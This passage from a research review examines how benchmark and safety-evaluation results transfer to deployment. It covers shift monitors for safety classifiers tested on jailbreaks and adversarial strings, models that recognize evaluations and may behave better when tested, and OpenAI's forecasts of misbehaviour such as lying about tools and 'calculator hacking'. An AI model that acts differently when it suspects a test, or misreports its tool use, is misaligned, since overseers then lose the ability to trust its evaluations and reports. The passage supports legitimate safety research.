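Smaller shifts sometimes came with higher loss rates. By all four measures, prompts shifted less between user groups than over time, but the loss rate between user groups was twice as high. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of their comparisons at a MAUVE of 0.54. In the time settings, where MAUVE also averaged 0.54, the loss rate was 44%. Predicting a loss rate from MAUVE therefore requires knowing what kind of shift produced the value.

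Shift and loss were more closely related within each way of dividing the data. Seegmiller and Preum report that the two were frequently correlated across user groups and places, and that both tended to increase with the time between training and test prompts. But the increase in loss over time must have been small, because each base model's loss rates in the time settings had a standard deviation of about five points, which is what sampling error alone would produce with 100 comparisons per setting.

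The design may explain part of the difference between the time division and the other two. In the time settings, the oracle's training data covered the whole period up to the test prompts, so much of it came from the same months as the other model's data. In the other settings, the two models' training data came from entirely different users or places. Some high-volume users also sent the same template many times with small changes, so when an oracle was trained on their prompts, its training data may have included near copies of the test prompts.

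Even so, a win rate of 2% is surprisingly low for two copies of the same base model. Seegmiller and Preum report how random samples score on the shift measures, but not how often a model loses to a copy trained on a different random sample of the same prompts. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much of the 87% comes from the shift.

LENS compares two models on the same new prompts, but a benchmark user needs to compare one model's results on new prompts with its results on old ones. The experiment suggests that small models benefit from training on prompts like those they will receive, but it doesn't measure how far any model's score fell.

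### Monitoring safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor for detecting shifts in a stream of prompts sent to a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. Leong used two small classifiers with 86 million parameters each and two large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

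Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set. The monitor ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores, comparing the latest 100 or 200 with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts. There were five shifted sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts;
- harmful prompts that mix languages;
- harmful passages inside long, harmless texts;
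- published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training;
- harmful prompts followed by a string of characters optimized to fool a classifier.

Leong ran 20 random repetitions of every combination, for a total of 800 runs. Leong counted a run as a success if the first alarm came after the shift began and a parallel stream of harmless prompts raised no alarm. By this standard, 694 runs (86.8%) succeeded. Every shifted stream set off an alarm at some point, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the shift or on the parallel stream.

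With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift on average, but the delay depended on both the classifier and the shift. For paraphrases, it averaged 28 prompts with one of the small classifiers and 70 with Llama Guard. For optimized strings, it averaged 37 with the same small classifier and 28 with Llama Guard.

As Leong points out, these figures measure how well the monitor detects a shift, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The streams changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A perfect classifier would have scored the new prompts much higher and set off the alarm quickly. A classifier that mistook the harmful prompts for harmless ones might have scored them the same as the earlier ones, leaving the monitor nothing to detect.

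False alarms were rare only when the traffic resembled the data Leong had used to set the threshold. When Leong tested one of the small classifiers on a more varied stream of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The extra alarms were statistically correct, since the varied prompts did have a different distribution of scores, and they counted as false only because no harmful prompts had arrived. Creative writing was the main cause. The classifier had rated 62% of the creative prompts as harmful, and Leong removed every prompt rated harmful before the test, so unfiltered traffic might set off even more alarms.

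### Density ratios that collapse

After an alarm, Leong used weighted conformal prediction to adjust the classifiers' prediction sets, aiming for 90% of sets to contain the correct category. A set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. The method requires a density ratio, which Leong estimated with a logistic regression that separated old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. Leong limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

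For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the old and new prompts perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, reweighting had no effect. The usual warning sign, a drop in effective sample size, didn't appear. Equal weights kept the effective sample size at about 300 out of 300, which would normally mean that reweighting had lost little precision.

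Perfect separation doesn't prove that the prompts differ. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a linear rule can almost always separate 500 points into any two groups, even random ones. Leong checked this for one of the small classifiers by randomly splitting unshifted prompts into groups of 300 and 200. The regression reached 94% accuracy on its training prompts but did little better than chance on held-out ones. Even without a shift, about 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

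Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For jailbreak prompts, the share of sets that contained the correct category rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not test whether the reduction restores coverage for other kinds of shift.

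The improvement is also weak evidence that the classifiers had become more reliable. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so no weighting of the old examples could show how a classifier handles harmful prompts. A set that contains both categories is always right, and Leong did not measure how many sets contained both. The weighted method may have succeeded partly by including both categories in more of the sets.

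The same collapse could affect a reweighted benchmark score. If every weight is at the limit, the reweighted score equals the original. An evaluator can check for this by counting the weights at the limit and by testing the regression on held-out prompts. If the regression also separates the held-out prompts perfectly, the benchmark and the traffic do differ, and there may be no overlap. Reducing the embedding would then produce usable weights only by discarding the information that separated the two samples, so conditional invariance might fail.

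### Models that recognize evaluations

Safety researchers worry that a model may behave better when it recognizes an evaluation than it does in ordinary use. They measure this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness, with something close to a classifier test that uses a language model as the classifier. They give the language model transcripts from evaluations and from deployment and ask which are which.

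Researchers usually report results as an AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript receives a higher "evaluation" score than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large benchmark of this kind, which Needham and colleagues built in 2025 from 1,000 transcripts. The best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Humans reached about 0.92 overall.

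Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a user or a grader would receive the output, and used the share of "evaluation" answers as the score. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a higher AUROC than the same company's older models.

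Even at the lowest of these figures, an input test would easily detect a shift. An AUROC of 0.76 implies that some cut-off classifies at least 65% of transcripts correctly when half come from each source. At that accuracy, a classifier test needs about 70 held-out transcripts for 80% power.

However, the models may have separated the two groups partly by writing style rather than by signs of an evaluation. The deployment transcripts came from public sources, and several models had written the replies in them. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in its score. All the judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like deployment, and regenerating up to nine of the final messages with another model did not remove the effect. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a checkerboard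 pattern similarly separated generated images from photographs.

The results also depended on how the question was worded. On transcripts from two work-related benchmarks, GPT-5.4 gave the "evaluation" answer at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation for the request, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from.

The UK AI Security Institute came closer to making evaluations indistinguishable from deployment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. A language model summarized the task in each session, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulation. Another language model played the user and produced the results of tool calls. The researchers then showed each model they tested a real session and a simulated one, and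 asked which was the evaluation. Most models were right less than half the time, and the best was right 62% of the time.

The models were better at telling simulated sessions from real ones when the simulated tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often noted that these situations were more sensitive than ordinary programming work. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from an unrealistic environment. Their simulation seems to have removed most of the second kind, although a better classifier might still tell the real and simulated sessions apart.

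### Format or purpose

Some researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations instead of asking it questions. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on those activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested represented evaluation and deployment differently in at least some layers.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, objects that such probes may detect only the format of a benchmark question. Devbunova trained probes on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts of similar length. Another language model then rewrote some of the user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova trained a second set of probes on evaluation and deployment prompts that each came in both formats. The table shows how often the probes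 at one layer classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | 0% | 100% |
| User prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded almost entirely to format. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The second probe did much better, but this doesn't show that the model has a general concept of evaluation. All the conversational evaluation prompts came from a single collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognize that collection.

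Format may matter less in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models classify prompts and explain their answers. For models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the explanations cited the format or artificial-looking details. For models with around 12 billion, about 60% did, while about 35% mentioned a remembered benchmark or discussed the prompt's purpose. These percentages describe the models' stated reasons, which may not be what determined their answers.

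### When recognition makes a score misleading

It makes no difference to an input test whether models recognize evaluations by format or by purpose. Either way, some feature of X is more common in evaluations than in deployment, so P and Q differ, and a sensitive test with enough data will detect the difference. Whether the benchmark score still holds depends on whether that feature changes the model's behaviour.

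Suppose every request in a safety evaluation contains a clue that it is a test, no user's request contains the clue, and the requests are otherwise alike. One model gives a harmless answer 98% of the time with or without the clue, so its score of 98% holds in deployment. Another model gives a harmless answer 98% of the time with the clue and 90% without it, so its score is eight points too high. A distribution-shift test on the requests gives the same result for both models because it doesn't examine their answers.

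Reweighting can't correct the second model's score, just as it can't correct for a new system prompt. Overlap fails if X includes the clue, and conditional invariance fails if it doesn't.

To distinguish the two models, a tester has to add or remove the clue while keeping the request the same, and then grade the answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers altered the internal activations linked to awareness of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another related experiment, adding thoughts about being evaluated to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model took covert actions.

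Souly and colleagues point out that, on sensitive tasks, a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't make the score misleading if the same suspicion arises in deployment. If the deployed model receives the same mix of tasks, it will suspect a test about as often as it did in the evaluation, so its behaviour in the evaluation will still be representative.

Some developers compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison, which resembles an earlier one by OpenAI. A model that mentions testing much more often in evaluations may behave differently in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

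The Beam report warns that a model that makes no such remarks may still be aware that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized evaluations 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the remarks would have suggested that awareness had declined.

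### The same prompts with different settings

Results can also change when the prompts stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the trained models and the distribution of questions fixed and changed quantization and temperature, two settings that companies often adjust when they run a model. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and a low temperature concentrates it on the most likely ones.

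The researchers tested eight small models on four multiple-choice or classification datasets, using three levels of quantization and four temperatures. For each of the 12 combinations of quantization and temperature, they chose a probability threshold so that the set of answers above it would contain the correct answer 90% of the time. They then applied these thresholds to models running with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer on three of the datasets, averaged over the models.

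| Dataset | Threshold from the same settings | Threshold from other settings, average | Threshold from other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, the average differences were only a few points. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, the average with other settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so Doula and Mühlhäuser could not give a general rule for how much changing the settings matters.

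Temperature can have this effect. Suppose that, at a temperature of 2, a model assigns a probability of 73% to a wrong answer and 27% to the correct one. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become 98% and 2%. If the threshold is 20%, the set contains the correct answer only at the higher temperature.

The audit measured the coverage of these sets, not accuracy. In the example, the model's first choice is wrong at both temperatures, so a benchmark that grades only that choice would give the same result. If the system picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, lowering the temperature reduces its chance of being correct on this question from 27% to 2%. On a question where the model prefers the correct answer, lowering the temperature would raise that chance.

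As in deployment C, no test on the prompts can detect such a change. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's confidence would probably detect a change of temperature, but it would raise an alarm whether or not accuracy had changed. Without any statistical test, a company can compare the settings used for the benchmark with those of the deployed system and, if they differ, run the benchmark again.

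## Forecasts checked against real deployment traffic

Most experiments on shift tests only simulate deployment. In June 2026, OpenAI published results from something closer to a field test. It compared its forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after release with the rates it then measured in ChatGPT. Other researchers have compared the questions in benchmarks and public chat logs with what people actually ask.

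### What people ask

Outside researchers often use public chat logs, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in place of private traffic. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023. Its users visited a research demonstration where they could pick a model from a list and adjust the temperature (*RAW*, 2026).

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, sorted both logs into the 23 categories that OpenAI used to describe ChatGPT conversations in 2025. The table shows eight of these categories.

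| Kind of request | ChatGPT | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Greetings and small talk | 2.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |

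About 32% of the conversations in either log would have to change category to match ChatGPT's mix. A classifier given only a conversation's category could therefore identify its source 66% of the time, and a test based on that classifier would need about 60 held-out conversations for 80% power.

The effect on a score depends on which kinds of conversation the model fails in. For example, an error that occurs only in conversations about health and personal care would be five times as common in ChatGPT as in WildChat.

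Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to how people reached the models, since both logs come from public access points rather than a finished product. Automated traffic may also contribute. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that the expanded version of WildChat, which Chang and colleagues used, contains huge spikes of automated prompts that repeat one template for tasks such as translation. The paper excludes data from September 2024 onwards for that reason.

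Benchmarks can differ from real use much more than the logs do. ClimaQA is a benchmark that language models generated from climate-science textbooks. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 3,000 of its questions with about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked chatbots. A language model labelled each question by topic, purpose and the kind of answer it called for.

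The share of questions about the atmosphere and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among users. Up to 60% of the benchmark questions were requests to look up a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted general advice or help with writing. Users tended to need paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark questions required single values, brief statements or multiple-choice answers. The differences in purpose and answer format remained when the researchers looked only at questions about the atmosphere.

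A classifier that knew only the topic could tell whether such a question came from the benchmark or from users about 82% of the time. Reweighting the benchmark would help little, because it has almost no questions about climate policy or the energy transition, which users often ask about. The study covers one benchmark in one field, and the researchers graded no answers, so it doesn't show whether models do better or worse on the users' questions.

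### The same questions in a chat window

A score can also fail to carry over even when the questions are identical. Evaluators usually reach a model through its API, a connection meant for software, while most people use a website or app that adds instructions and processing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions both ways to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They used nine benchmarks and ran every question five times. They switched off memory, and tools where possible, and submitted each question to all the systems within seconds.

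Scores averaged 3.4 points lower in the chat interface than through the API, and the average gap for individual systems ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points. The gap varied more on individual benchmarks. GPT-5.4 Thinking lost 19 points on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 28 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Rankings also changed, with an average correlation of 0.52 between the API and interface rankings. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a benchmark where they ranged from 12% to 63%.

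A distribution-shift test on the questions would find no shift here, because the API and the interface received the same questions. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the interface by adding circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests, but the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the interface served exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap may reflect different versions.

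### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, takes its inputs from real conversations and changes the model that answers them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each one. The message and its history are the prefix.
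2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind, and have a language model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, ranging from harassment and sexual content to inventing a tool's results.

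The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved procedure. By then people were already using the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 results below use the second set.

### How the forecasts did

The researchers compared the simulation with challenging prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already uses these in its safety evaluations. The prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the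 challenging prompts in 16.

The contrast between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six errors with challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. Also, a developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and can only look for large changes in the forecast. In the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least that size in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 (83%). The challenging prompts predicted a change that large in 17 cases and got the direction right in 13 (76%).

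The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
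|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team's main hypothesis was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives the most weight to common behaviours. The simulation's largest gain was on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more on fabricated facts and a smaller amount on calculator hacking.

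The simulation had a smaller error than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those 11 categories.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had registered a GPT-5.2 rate of 74 for fabricated facts instead of the correct 267.7. The mistake had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The simulation did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmation, because that analysis also includes a correction they made after they knew the outcomes.

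The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it were searching. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, and assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the team later replayed that release, the automatic search found the behaviour, so the method could have given a warning in that case.

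### Where the errors came from

Two things could have caused such an error. People may have had different conversations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, or the model may have behaved differently in the replay than it did in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 once more after its release, this time on prefixes from its own traffic. Each category then has three rates:

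- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes;
- M, from GPT-5.4 replayed on its own prefixes;
- R, the real rate in ChatGPT.

F and M come from the same model in the same replay environment, so any difference between them comes from the prefixes. M and R come from the same model and the same traffic, so any difference between them comes from the environment. The whole error is the product of the two:

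F / R = (F / M) × (M / R).

This is the split of a change in score into a part for the inputs and a part for the outcomes, with ratios instead of differences. The two errors can cancel. If F is 10, M is 20 and R is 10, the forecast is exactly right even though each part is wrong by a factor of two.

The replay environment contributed more to the largest errors than the prefixes did. In a perfect replay environment, M would equal R, and the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. It follows that M for calculator hacking was at most about 4 in 100,000, so even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay produced the behaviour at no more than about an eighth of the real rate.

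The researchers suspect the main cause was their software, which generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because the result of a web search or a command depends on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

One solution is to simulate the tools with another language model. The team tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and had it pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results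 and read-only network services.

### What a test on the inputs would have found

Williams and colleagues did not run a two-sample test on the prefixes, but their three rates suggest that the conversations changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, by enough to move one rate by a factor of about 2.5. With about 200,000 conversations from the first period and 700,000 from the second, a sensitive test would very probably have detected the change. It would not have shown which of the 20 rates would change, or in which direction.

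The same test would have missed the larger problem, because M and R come from the same traffic and comparing their prefixes would show no difference, as in deployment C. Including tool results in X might have revealed some of the mismatch, since those results can differ between the replay and ChatGPT.

A test on prefixes also could not have predicted that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple with GPT-5.4. The simulation came close to the new rate with prefixes taken only from GPT-5.2's conversations, because it graded GPT-5.4's replies.

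A developer can check the environment before a release by replaying the current model on its own recent traffic and comparing the graded replies with those the model gave in deployment. Both sets answer the same prefixes, so any difference larger than chance suggests that the environment caused it.

The rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI altered its system prompts during these periods, so a change in what people asked is only one possible cause. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began, and the researchers now think more recent prefixes might have given better forecasts.

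### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private traffic, so the team repeated the procedure with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, it was right 63.9% of the time.

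That is a modest loss of accuracy for a large shift in the inputs. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that even a crude test would easily distinguish them from ChatGPT's. The test would correctly detect the shift, but a tester who then discarded the WildChat results would lose some useful rough estimates.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. In the six categories most related to work with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single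 greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as it had in ChatGPT.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat error in the categories that depend on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

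### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Real prefixes also lack most of the clues models use to recognize evaluations. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, 5.12% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of standard tests. Those tests included AIME and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. The model seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions.

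A classifier test using these answers on equal numbers of records would separate any of the standard tests from real traffic with about 97% accuracy, but it would hardly separate the replayed conversations from the real ones. A significance test would still flag the difference of 0.26 points between replayed and real conversations, although it hardly matters for a forecast. With 224,000 replayed and 300,000 real conversations, that difference is about four standard errors if the conversations are independent.

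The team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being tested. It found them in 0.018% of the real conversations, 0.007% of the replayed ones and 26.8% of the tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). The replay used prefixes from GPT-5.2's own traffic, so the results don't show how close the real and replayed rates would be with prefixes from an earlier model.

### Limits of the forecasts

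The results apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The main sample left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, OpenAI employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The graders also looked only for misbehaviour, so the study did not test whether a model solves users' mathematics problems as often as its benchmark score suggests.

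GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the real replies. If it misses some kind of deception, both rates will be too low, so the forecast can match the outcome even though both are wrong. In several categories, the grader has to read the model's reasoning, for example to check whether the model presented as true something it had doubted. This will work less well if the reasoning becomes less revealing. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, that later model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

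Each replay covers a single reply, so if a new model leads people into different kinds of conversation, the old prefixes will not include those conversations. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour that never appears in 200,000 independent replies could still have a rate of 1.5 in 100,000. The team also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It concluded that no new kind was more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for that assumption, because calculator hacking is the only new behaviour the search is known to have found.

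All of this evidence comes from OpenAI studying its own models with data outsiders cannot inspect, although it did publish the failed hypothesis and a correction that counted against its method. OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.
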